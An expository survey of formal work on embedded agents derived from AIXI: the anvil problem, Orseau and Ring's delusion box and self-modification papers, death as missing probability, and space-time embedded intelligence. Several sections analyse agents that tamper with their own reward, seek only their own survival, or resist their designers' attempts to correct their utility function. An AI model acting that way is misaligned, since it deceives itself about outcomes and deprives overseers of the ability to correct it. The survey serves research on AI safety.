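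According to Cole Wyeth, his co-author on embeddedness failures, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil. People, after all, long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. Hutter expects AIXI to watch its own arm through its camera, as a person watches a hand writing, and so to form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces the action bits. A LessWrong commenter replied that pain protects people, and that those who can't feel it do blind, maim and kill themselves through carelessness. Wyeth answered that engineers can substitute for pain by lowering the reward when sensors report a risk to the body. This may work, but the agent's caution would then come from its designers and not from understanding what the anvil would do. Wyeth also remarked that he had never seen anyone argue the anvil problem very rigorously. AIXI isn't guaranteed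 to learn to protect itself, but no one has proved that it would destroy itself.

### Code that the environment can read and write

In two 2011 papers, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring changed the model so that an agent could be harmed. Both papers start from AIXI and vary its goal. They won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize.

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, let the agent rewrite its own code and gave the environment read-only access to that code. Such an agent is "mortal" in the sense that it may turn itself into something that no longer pursues its goal. They use the "Simpleton Gambit" to test whether an agent would change itself to its own detriment by becoming a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action. Because the environment can read the code, it can give the simpleton more reward than it gives the original agent. If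 the simpleton would receive the highest possible reward for ever, a pure reward maximiser has no reason to refuse the change, because no cleverer program could receive more.

The companion paper adds two dangers. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, first keep the agent's code fixed and give it a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program. If $o^e$ is what the world sends, the agent receives $d(o^e)$, where the function d is part of its own action. Then they let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. They compare four kinds of agent in both settings:

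| Agent | What it maximises | With a delusion box | When the environment can also rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum for ever | Acts like an agent whose only aim is to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself the observations that count as success | May first hide, remove threats or negotiate for safety, and then use the box |
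| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Comes to resemble a survival agent, at some cost in information |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses it can rule out | Does not use the box consistently | Behaves as before, but more timidly |

The reinforcement learner's choice comes down to a short calculation. Let P be its probability that the environment contains a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

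$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average of 0.5 will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that expects 0.9 has to be about 91 per cent sure. The knowledge-seeking agent has no such threshold, because it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from a sequence that it wrote itself.

In the mortal version, the agent's program is a text stored in the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program actually runs. Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. They argue that an ideal reinforcement learner with a delusion box acts exactly as the survival agent does, because the box lets it always give itself a reward of 1, and it receives less only if something has replaced its program.

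They show this for a special case in which the only possible replacement is a simpleton that sets its own reward to 0. The agent can also see the true state of the world even while it falsifies its reward. This builds much of the conclusion into the set-up, because a replacement that earned full reward would break the equivalence. There is still a plausible general worry that an agent which controls its own reward has little left to do except protect that control.

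Survival agents can fail to explore. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's program for one step each time the agent tries action 0, then restores it. Once the agent gives this possibility enough weight, it never tries action 0 again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior keeps AIXI from exploring in much the same way.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Their agent is also only partly inside its world, because the environment stores its program but an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs it. Orseau and Ring dropped the outside device in a later model, where the environment does the computing.

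The environment can also alter a real machine's memory, which is stored in hardware, whereas AIXI always has a perfect record of its history. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, built a framework for agents whose environment can change their memories. They found that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. A small example makes this plausible. Suppose a machine pays out when someone presses left and then right, and the environment wipes the agent's memory after each press. A deterministic agent is in the same state both times, so it presses the same button twice and never wins. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each press wins one time in four. An agent with AIXI's perfect record would know which press it was on, so it would not need the coin.

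### Death as missing probability

These papers add mortality to AIXI by changing the model. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a form of mortality in Hutter's original mathematics. They interpret whatever probability AIXI's semimeasure does not give to any next percept as the chance that the agent dies:

$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h, a).$$

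If no percept arrives, the agent's policy has nothing to work on and the agent takes no further action.

For example, an agent might plan for two cycles and have three buttons. "Cautious" always gives a reward of 0.5. "Bold" gives a reward of 0.8 with probability 0.7 and otherwise produces no percept, so its L is 0.3. "Off" never produces a percept, so its L is 1.

- In the second cycle, cautious is worth 0.5, bold 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and off 0. The agent would press bold.
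- In the first cycle, cautious is worth 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06. Bold is worth 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.56), or about 0.95, because dying now also loses the second cycle. Off is worth 0. The agent presses cautious.

If we subtract 1 from every reward, cautious gives −0.5 and bold gives −0.2 if the agent survives. In the second cycle, the best button is then off, which gives 0. In the first cycle, cautious is worth −0.5, bold is worth 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.14, and off is worth 0. This reverses the agent's order of preference, so it switches itself off immediately.

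In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change behaviour, since every policy loses equally. Here it can, because the subtraction stops when the agent dies. Martin and colleagues prove that, for any agent that maximises expected reward, no longer receiving percepts is equivalent to permanently entering a state with a reward of 0. This makes precise the specialist's claim that silence is no different from a fixed observation and a fixed reward, though the fixed reward has to be exactly 0. Leaving aside situations in which no action has any value, they also prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative. A designer who wants the agent to treat death differently can add an explicit death state and choose its reward.

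They tentatively suggest a safety device on this basis. A system with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, so nobody would need to specify a tripwire in advance. They admit that a suicidal machine is itself dangerous and that it would be hard to design a safe way for it to destroy itself.

The risk of death can also mislead an agent as it learns. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two accounts of the bold button. On one account each press kills it with probability 0.3, and on the other the button is safe and always gives a reward of 0.8. Each press the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous account by 0.7. Only the agent's death would support that account, and the agent can't learn from its own death. After five presses it gives the dangerous account a probability of about 14 per cent, and after ten about 3 per cent. Its estimate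 of the chance of dying on the next press has then fallen from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent. If the dangerous account is true, the real chance is still 30 per cent, and only about one such agent in 35 survives ten presses.

Martin and colleagues prove this in general. For a risky computable environment, AIXI's weight shifts towards a safe version of that environment, and its estimated chance of death tends to zero along the actions it takes. The estimate need not fall for actions it never takes, so they write that AIXI learns that it will live forever, "but not necessarily that it is immortal". For example, if one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, AIXI keeps taking the safe action and gets no evidence against the hypothesis that the jump would kill it.

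Bensinger was wrong to say that AIXI cannot represent death at all. He was closer to the truth about what it can learn from experience, because surviving a danger will not by itself teach AIXI that it is deadly. If AIXI starts out assigning a substantial probability to an anvil killing it, it can keep that belief as long as it never drops one on itself. If the probability starts very low, AIXI needs indirect evidence to raise it, such as a physical model in which the anvil's blow cuts AIXI's own cable.

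The version of AIXI also matters. In Hutter's one-line equation, a program counts only if it produces every percept up to the last cycle, so a program that stops producing them early contributes nothing, not even the rewards it gave before stopping. Wyeth says that criticisms of AIXI for assuming its own survival apply to this older form. Martin and colleagues use a later definition, which calculates the value cycle by cycle and counts rewards until the agent dies.

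### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that modifies itself may keep all its powers but end up with a different goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently intelligent systems would guard against this, since a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a mathematical version of the argument, in which an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value will not change its utility function, the rule that rates how good each history is.

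In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when Omohundro's argument fails. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The model covers both deliberate rewriting and accidental changes, such as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. The agent selects policies by name, as it might select programs by their text. It can't have a name for every policy, because the set of policies defined over these actions is always larger than the set of names.

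They give the example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it does so depends on how its designers defined expected utility. Suppose that it plays one game per step, that a win is worth 1, and that it wins 60 per cent of its games now but would win 1 per cent if it no longer cared about the result:

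| Value function | Utility function used for later games | Policy assumed for later moves | Expected utility per game after the change | Without the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one the agent will have then | Either | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one the agent will have then | 0.01 | 0.6 |

A hedonistic agent makes the change, a realistic agent refuses, and an ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may make the change by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general. For realistic agents, they show that along the history that actually occurs, every policy the agent may later adopt does as well as its original policy, judged by its original utility function. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true for ignorant agents.

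They observe that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant. This is probably the best short description of the anvil problem. A dualistic agent has no desire to smash its own processor, but it sees no harm in doing so beyond what shows up in its percepts.

A realistic agent with the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If it is meant to learn its values over time, it may want to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove any tendency to explore that lowers its expected utility. The proof also doesn't rule out the chess player altering the chess program to report false victories, which is the same problem as the delusion box.

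The proof also depends on two assumptions that may not hold for an embedded agent. The first is that the agent knows in advance what each modification would do to it, which people who worry about the anvil problem doubt. Everitt and colleagues name this as the next assumption to relax. The second is that percepts don't depend on which modifications the agent has made. This rules out environments that read the agent's code and respond to it, and therefore the Simpleton Gambit. In this respect the 2016 model is less embedded than the 2011 models, though its theorems are sharper.

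### Damage as evidence

Wyeth has proposed a change to AIXI that would let it learn about such damage. He started from a disagreement with Hutter that turned out to be about how AIXI should act "off-policy", meaning after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. Normally AIXI takes its recorded actions as given and does not treat them as evidence about its environment. If electrodes in its processor make it choose badly, it carries on without learning that electrodes affect its choices.

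In Wyeth's version, the agent ignores the record of its actions. It works out from its percepts alone what it would have chosen in each earlier cycle:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}),$$

where π is AIXI's usual policy. It then plans as if these had been its actions.

Suppose a device in the processor changes the command "left" to "right" whenever a red lamp is on. Ordinary AIXI finds "right" in its record and sees its right arm move, so it detects no discrepancy. The modified agent works out that it must have chosen "left" but sees its right arm move, which is evidence that something intervenes when the lamp is on. It can learn to compensate for the lamp's effect or to avoid the lamp.

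Let f be a rule that replaces chosen actions with others, possibly at random, and let μ be the environment. Define $\mu_f$ as the environment that applies f to whatever action it receives and then behaves like μ. Wyeth proves that when f corrupts the modified agent in μ, every sequence of percepts has the same probability as when an uncorrupted AIXI acts in $\mu_f$. If f is computable, $\mu_f$ is in AIXI's hypothesis class, so the modified agent deals with the interference as well as AIXI deals with any other feature of an unknown world. This proves the point of the specialist's example of cycle 718, but for an agent that differs from AIXI as usually defined.

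The extension of this argument to anvils is informal. Engineers would show the agent plenty of the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its processor before giving it strong arms. The agent would learn that interference follows physical laws, and that crushing its processor would probably cause permanent interference and perhaps end its reward. It would still be unable to believe that its choices come from the processor.

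The theorem also assumes that the agent remembers its percepts correctly and recalculates its past choices without error. A real machine would do both on hardware that the anvil could destroy, and Orseau and Ring's work on memory began from the fact that the world can alter such hardware. Wyeth concedes that a real machine could only approximate the ideal choices. If it gained more computing power, it might regard its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted and seek even more computing power to prevent corruption, though he has not been able to prove that it would.

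### Priority for mortality and for self-modification

Yudkowsky's comment is the earliest statement found that AIXI cannot take account of its own destruction. Its exact date depends on the thread, but readers recalled that he posted it on Overcoming Bias before the discussion moved to LessWrong, which opened in 2009. The comment contains no definitions. Ashby's 1952 model had already included death, but his organism had no beliefs about death that could be wrong.

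Academics did the formal work. In a 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau criticised the usual assumption that "agents exist 'outside' of the environment". That paper and its companion contain the earliest models found for this report in which an agent like AIXI can lose its own code. Bensinger quoted their work on the delusion box in 2014, so the safety community knew of this research. Martin and colleagues later defined death for the unmodified AIXI. They cite a MIRI paper on shutting agents down, but not Yudkowsky's comment or Bensinger's posts.

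Academic work on self-modification goes back further. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. Omohundro gave an informal argument in 2008 that agents have reason to keep their goals. In 2011 Orseau and Ring, and also Hibbard, formalised self-modification for agents like AIXI. Everitt and colleagues credit both with value functions equivalent to the realistic one in their own paper. The safety community started from academic models on this topic and acknowledged it. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) adopts a model similar to Orseau and Ring's. Its agents approve a change to themselves only if they can prove it safe, much as a Gödel machine does. The safety community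 also influenced academic work, since the paper by Everitt and colleagues grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme.

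## Orseau and Ring's agents computed by their environment

In 2012, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removed the outside device that had run the agent's program in their 2011 models. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained the idea by asking which initial setting of the bits in a block of memory, on some computer or robot in a realistic world, leads to the best expected future according to some measure of utility. The 2012 paper turns this question into an equation.

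### From Legg's measure to an agent in the world

Orseau and Ring reach the equation by altering older definitions one piece at a time:

| Definition | Where the agent's code is | What runs it | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's measure | Outside the world | An outside device | None |
| Russell's bounded optimality | Outside the world | A given type of computer | The time and memory of that computer |
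| The two combined | Outside the world, where the agent can rewrite it | An outside machine | A fixed number of steps per cycle and a fixed memory |
| Space-embedded agent | In the world, which can rewrite it | An outside device | None |
| Space-time-embedded agent | In the world | The world | A maximum length for the first program, then whatever the world allows |

Shane Legg's measure is the Legg–Hutter score from 2007, which Orseau and Ring write as a recursion. If h is the history so far, the value of policy π is

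$$V(\pi, h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) \sum_o \xi(o \mid h, a)\,[\,r + V(\pi, hao)\,],$$

where ξ is the weighted mixture of all computable environments and r is the reward contained in observation o. The formula averages over the agent's possible actions and the observations that may follow, and adds the reward at this step to the value of everything after it. Thinking costs nothing under this measure, and Orseau and Ring point out that a machine built to maximise it would compute for ever without taking a single action.

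The computer scientist Stuart Russell had included the cost of thinking in 1995, before AIXI existed. His "bounded optimality" starts from a particular computer architecture M and compares the programs that M can run. In each cycle, M runs the program for a fixed slice of real time, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program has not produced an action by then, M sends a default action and the computation carries on in the next slice. The best program is

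$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi^M} \sum_{q} p(q)\, V(\pi, q),$$

where $\Pi^M$ is the set of programs that M can run and p(q) is the weight of environment q. AIXI looks for the best action in each cycle, however long the search takes. Russell's definition looks for the best program, and a program that thinks for too long loses value through its default actions.

Orseau and Ring combine the two. Their agent has $\tilde t$ computation steps per cycle and $\tilde l$ bits of memory, which must hold both its code and anything it remembers. In each cycle it reads the latest observation, then outputs an action and the program it will run next. The next program might be the present one with the observation written into it, so for this agent remembering something is a way of modifying itself. Orseau and Ring also replace reward with a utility function u, which gives every history a number between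 0 and 1, and weight future steps by numbers $\gamma_t$ that add up to 1. An ordinary computer could run the best program by this definition, but nobody can compute which program that is, because the definition averages over all computable environments.

In the space-embedded model, the agent's code and memory lie in the environment, which can overwrite them, much as in the 2011 papers. Orseau and Ring noticed that this makes actions and observations unnecessary, because the environment can write information directly into the agent's memory and read what the agent has written there. The history then consists only of a sequence of memory contents.

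Such an agent could in principle predict that its programmers, who are part of its environment, will give it new sensors or more efficient code. AIXI and AIXItl cannot represent this. A Gödel machine could handle a restricted form of it if its designers added a protocol for outsiders to submit new code, perhaps with a proof that the code is an improvement.

### An environment that punishes one program

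Reading the agent's code also gives the environment a new kind of power over it. Orseau and Ring state that no reward-seeking agent is then asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. "Asymptotically" means in the long run, after any amount of learning. The proof is short:

- Take any agent π, and consider an environment that contains a copy of π's text and compares it with the agent's program at the start.
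- If the texts match, the reward is 0 at every step for ever. If they differ, it is 1 at every step.
- In this environment π averages 0 and every other agent averages 1, so π never catches up.
- Since such an environment exists for every π, no agent is as good as all the others everywhere.

The environment in the proof responds to the program's text, not its behaviour, so adding a blank line to π would raise its reward from 0 to 1.

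A similar trap exists in the standard model, where an environment can give a reward of 0 for ever after one particular first action and 1 for ever after any other. An agent can avoid that trap by choosing a different first action, but π cannot avoid the trap in Orseau and Ring's environment whatever it does, even if it knows exactly how the environment works.

One agent can still be best on average despite this result. An environment that contains the text of a million-bit program is usually very complex, so the universal prior gives it almost no weight.

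### The final equation

In the space-embedded model, an outside device still computes what the agent proposes. Orseau and Ring's last change is to let the environment compute that too. They mean more than running the agent and the environment on the same machine: the environment's own dynamics carry out the agent's computation, as the physics of a chip carries out a program. The agent's proposal and the environment's response merge into a single step, which leaves

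$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1),$$

$$V(h) := \sum_{x \in \Pi} \rho(x \mid h)\,[\,\gamma_t\, u(hx) + V(hx)\,].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's memory at step t. Orseau and Ring still call it a policy, but it is only a string of bits. The sequence h now contains only the strings before step t. The string x is a possible content at step t, and hx is h with x added at the end.
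- $\Pi$ is the set of all such strings, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of those with at most $\tilde l$ bits.
- $\rho(x \mid h)$ is the probability that the memory will contain x next, given what it has contained so far. This one function covers the processor that runs the code, the power supply, the programmers and everything else in the world.
- $u(hx)$ is the utility of the sequence up to step t, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of that step.
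- $V$ is the expected total of all the weighted utilities still to come.

Only the first program has a length limit. Without one, Orseau and Ring say, the best program might be infinitely long, since nothing is known about the environment at the start. Presumably a longer program could always prepare for more possible environments. The limit $\tilde l$ is the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. After the first step, the environment determines how much memory the agent has, so a program that gains access to a second computer may grow well beyond $\tilde l$. The environment also determines how much computation happens between steps, so the time limit $\tilde t$ is no longer needed. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that in a finite environment even the first program would need no explicit limit.

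Orseau and Ring say that the equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build artificial general intelligence in the real world. Those people can choose what to put into a machine's memory, but not what the world does to the machine afterwards.

### An agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life. The initial program is the state of a square block of $\tilde l$ cells, and the cells around the square may be in any state. The square contains a pattern that they call the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 while the pattern lasts and 0 afterwards. If gliders arriving from outside can destroy the heart, the best program is the one that keeps it intact for the longest expected time. With a large enough square, this may require the agent to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently. Beer asked only which surroundings a glider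 would survive, and his analysis involved no choice of program.

For a worked example, let the first step after the start have weight 1/2, the second 1/4 and step t weight $2^{-t}$. Suppose that a program preserves the heart with probability s at every step, and that a destroyed heart never returns. The chance that the heart is still there at step t is $s^t$, so

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} s^t = \frac{s}{2-s}.$$

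The recursion gives the same answer. With probability s, the heart survives the step, and the agent earns 1/2 and faces the same problem again with all rewards halved, so V = s(1/2 + V/2).

- A program that surrounds the heart with a barrier has s = 0.95 and scores 0.95/1.05, or about 0.905.
- A program that tries to dodge the gliders has s = 0.8 and scores 0.8/1.2, or about 0.667.
- A third program survives the first step with probability 0.8, but spends that step building defences outside its original square. After that its survival chance is 0.99 per step. It scores 0.8 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 0.99/1.01), or about 0.792.

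The barrier scores highest, but the third program would if the weights fell more slowly. If the first weight is 0.01 and each later weight is 0.99 times the one before, the barrier scores about 0.16 and the third program about 0.40. The third program uses the freedom to grow after the first step, but growing gives it the highest score only if later steps have enough weight.

Someone outside the grid makes this comparison, considering three versions of the world and picking one by its score. Each run contains only one of the three programs, and its cells follow the usual rule of the game, so the dodging program receives no information that a barrier would have scored more. McCarthy and Hayes defined what an automaton can do by cutting its output wires and supplying any signals in place of its own. Orseau and Ring make one such cut, at the start, and supply the whole program rather than individual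 signals.

The agent also does not have to represent its own goal. The functions u and γ determine which program is best, but that program's code might not include them. For example, a program could protect the heart perfectly without containing any description of a heart.

### Questions about choice, identity and death

Orseau and Ring acknowledge that their agent does not choose anything in the usual sense, because its choices result from the environment's computation on the agent's bits. They place "genuine choice" in whatever process defines the first program, such as a team of programmers. But they add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent is ultimately a product of the world's initial conditions. This makes it possible to ask which environments are most likely to have produced a given set of bits that implements an intelligent agent. The question makes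 no sense in the standard model, where the agent simply exists from the first step.

They list other questions that the framework makes it possible to discuss, but don't try to answer them. One is who the agent is. Its identity might lie in its first program, its utility function, its weighting of the future, or some combination of these. The others are what an agent is, where it ends, and what it means for it to live or die.

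The last two are hard because $\pi_t$ need not follow the agent. After the first step, $\pi_t$ is only the part of the world that the utility function takes into account. Orseau and Ring allow this part to be the entire environment, while the first program remains limited to $\tilde l$ bits. The heart may drift away from its original cells. The utility function could also ignore the heart and count every live cell on the grid. In that case, a program might reach the highest score by destroying itself in a way that fills the grid with live cells. This would be a success under the equation, but deciding whether the agent had also died would require a definition of the agent, which the equation does not contain.

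Orseau and Ring also deal with self-reference indirectly. An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so its calculation should take itself into account. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by assigning a value to each possible program and selecting the program with the highest value. That program may handle self-reference or ignore it, whichever works better in its environment. This is a valid way to define the best program, but it doesn't help a program that has to do the reasoning itself.

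### Where the probabilities come from

The example assumed the numbers 0.95 and 0.8. In the equation they would come from ρ, and in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) objects that ρ must already contain our beliefs about the environment. He says the framework describes the problem facing humans who want to build an embedded agent, but "sheds little light" on how an agent could learn about a world that contains it.

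Hibbard had made much the same objection a few months earlier. He called the framework elegant and said it assumes so little that it can express any way an agent might be embedded or change. For the same reason, it has no rule for calculating ρ from observations. He proposed an agent that learns approximate models of itself and its environment, and uses the self-model to estimate the value of an improvement.

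Orseau and Ring wrote that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", and suggested using a universal distribution biased by whatever relevant knowledge people have. The result then depends mostly on the bias. A plain universal prior over sequences of memory contents favours short descriptions, and a continuation that repeats the same bits forever has about the shortest description possible. That continuation would be correct for an unused disk, but the prior does not include the fact that the bits are a program, or that a processor is about to run them. AIXI's prior needs less of this bias, because each of its hypotheses already specifies how percepts depend on actions.

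Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, did specify ρ. He took the universal prior over sequences of mind-states, which are detailed descriptions of a brain at a moment, and updated it on the agent's present mind-state. He argues that a human brain is so complex that the shortest description of a real one consists of the laws of physics plus directions for finding that brain in the resulting universe. Hypotheses that include physics therefore get most of the weight. He derives from this that an agent in state a should value the utility of another mind-state b in rough proportion to $2^{-K(b \mid a)}$, where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that produces b from a, so similar minds count for more.

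Leuenberger's argument depends on the universe having already produced the mind in question, so it is less useful for comparing programs that nobody has written yet, which Orseau and Ring's equation requires. Soares's objection therefore still shows that the equation is not a theory of learning, but the equation remains valid as a statement of what an agent's builders want.

### The designer outside the world

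Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring define intelligence through the choices of "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside". An embedded agent cannot step outside the universe to decide how to think.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that when people write down a decision problem, they usually describe a situation first and then ask which agent would do well in it. By then they have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, a step that Demski and Garrabrant call "most of the work". In Orseau and Ring's equation, the hole is a block of memory at the first step. Taking the "arg max" over $\pi_1$ treats the world as a function from programs to values, just as AIXI treats it as a function from actions to rewards.

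Orseau and Ring's division between agent and environment is less artificial than most, because programmers really do face a blank block of memory that they can fill in different ways. But the programmers are inside the world, so they can't calculate V, which would require them to predict a universe that includes themselves.

Fallenstein and Soares had already considered a designer of this kind, arguing that the equation also represents the goal of a self-improving AI deciding what its next version should be. AIXI takes its future selves for granted, but an agent using Orseau and Ring's framework would see its future selves as ordinary parts of the environment and would need reasons to believe that they will behave well. Leaving its code unchanged would need the same justification as a complete redesign.

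Orseau and Ring avoid self-reference by having someone outside the agent calculate each successor's value. The agent can't rely on that here, so it must reason about programs at least as powerful as itself. Fallenstein and Soares found that one natural way of doing this lets an agent put off an important task for ever, while another stops it from approving obviously safe changes.

Fallenstein and Soares simplified the framework a good deal to get these results. In their "myopic" version, the agent makes a single observation o and takes a single action a, and a function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility. The action includes the internal state the agent leaves itself in. The agent needs only a mathematical definition of EU and never has to calculate its value. This version restores the input and output channels that Orseau and Ring had removed, but it allows for the channels to fail. At the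 next step, the agent receives either an observation or a special error value, which means that the boundary between agent and environment has broken down. If there is an error, a fixed number stands for the expected utility, and the model does not describe what happens next.

### The Heating Up game

Soares's 2015 report uses a small decision problem to test what the framework can do. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, the most the box is meant to allow. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, a scrambling function that takes a great deal of computation to undo. The box also has a thermometer, and it destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

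The standard model cannot represent this game. Two programs can both send X after the same history, one after a fast search and the other after a slow search that gives the processor time to cool. The box gives the first program nothing and the second ten prizes. In the standard model, the environment receives only the action, so it must treat both programs the same way.

When the report came out, a reader objected on a forum that the agent could be given a heat sensor and learn from experience which actions go with high temperatures. Soares replied that the missing channel runs the other way, from the agent's heat to the environment. He granted that an agent with a high Legg–Hutter score might do well at the game if someone added such a channel, but the score does not measure this ability. AIXItl would almost certainly fail, because it cannot consider computing less for a few steps.

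The sensor would help more than this exchange suggests, but it does not solve the whole problem. An agent with a sensor could learn that it tends to run hot when it faces a certain type of box, and could walk away from those boxes. It could not decide to think more slowly, because thinking speed is not one of its available actions. A designer could add "think slowly" to those actions, but the same problem would arise for any other physical side effect the designer forgot, such as fan noise.

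In Orseau and Ring's framework the game needs no extra channel, because ρ describes the hardware and the box together. If utility is the number of prizes divided by ten, a program that takes one prize scores 0.1. A program that searches at full speed overheats and scores 0. If a program that searches slowly has a 70 per cent chance of staying cool and opening the box, its expected score is 0.7. The slow search is the best of the three as long as its chance of success is above 10 per cent.

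Soares uses the game to ask how to locate the agent in its environment and how to identify the actions it "could have taken". Orseau and Ring in effect answer the first question by stipulating a block of memory, and they replace the second with a question about which programs someone could have written there. Both answers work for a designer who knows that the third program's chance is 70 per cent. An agent facing the box would have to find that out for itself, perhaps without running the search that might overheat it. In the same forum discussion, another reader suggested a machine whose computations have side effects on its environment. Soares said the idea was very similar to Orseau and Ring's, and that the big question was still which distribution over environments to use.

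### Generality and its price

The framework represents the Heating Up game easily because it can represent almost anything, which is the basis of a third criticism. Wyeth and Hutter say the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but makes so few assumptions that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

By 2013, Orseau had heard similar complaints from people who worried that a theory of arbitrary blocks of bits loses the essential feature of an agent, which is that it deals with inputs and outputs. He replied that the framework does cover stones, which ignore their inputs and always output the same thing, but that the real world is like this too. If an AI can copy itself and spread its parts over many computers and robots, it is hard to say which thing is the agent. He answered "don't blame the framework, blame the real world" to those who found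 the framework too difficult to work with.

That is a good defence of the framework as a description, but a theory should also produce results, and here Wyeth and Hutter have a point. The 2012 paper's one general result about what agents can achieve concerns the space-embedded model, in which an outside device still does the computing. For the final equation, the paper offers only examples and questions. Orseau and Ring concede that, for narrow AI, their framework might be a step backward from Russell's, because it hides the loop of action and observation, making an agent's actions harder to reason about.

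Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles. One can prove much more about this version, but it brings back the assumption of unlimited computing power, which Orseau and Ring set out to remove. Neither approach so far combines realistic limits on computing power with strong theorems.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) get further by assuming more about the environment. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, they note that the embedded extension of AIXI did not deal with learning under limited capacity. Their environment must be able to simulate any algorithm, and all its parts must follow the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. An agent is an automaton that occupies a finite part of this environment. They prove that if the automaton's input cells are exactly the surrounding cells that determine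 its internal state over some number of steps, it is equivalent to an ordinary agent interacting with a partly hidden environment.

So the standard model is a special case, correct under a strict condition. In the Game of Life, for example, the set of cells that can affect a region grows with each step one looks ahead, so an agent with a few fixed sensors would usually violate this condition.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal, "interactivity", which rewards an agent for behaviour that becomes more complex while remaining predictable from its past. The agent's capacity limits how much interactivity it can achieve, and an agent that stops learning achieves less than it could. In their experiments, deep nonlinear neural networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear ones achieved more as they got larger. They used the Game of Life only to show that suitable environments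 exist, and did not build these agents inside it. Their work suggests that Orseau and Ring's framework can support theorems once someone specifies ρ further.

### Contact between the two groups

Orseau and Ring cite no MIRI publication in their paper. They build on work by Legg, Russell, Hutter and Schmidhuber, and compare embedding the agent to the move from dualism to physicalism in philosophy. Orseau said in the interview that embedding the agent was in a sense obvious, and that to the best of his knowledge nobody had done it before from this point of view. The words "from this point of view" are needed because Ashby had treated organism and environment as one system sixty years earlier. The paper's formal measure of intelligence is the earliest found for an agent that its environment computes.

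Luke Muehlhauser conducted the interview for MIRI, which published it on 6 September 2013. He called the agent's separation from its environment a "long-standing issue in AI". In an answer that also bears on the anvil problem, Orseau said that even a traditional agent can predict that an anvil will destroy its body, provided that the body, including its sensors and limbs, counts as part of the environment. The traditional model becomes unsafe only when something can alter the brain, and he expected future AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to tamper with their code.

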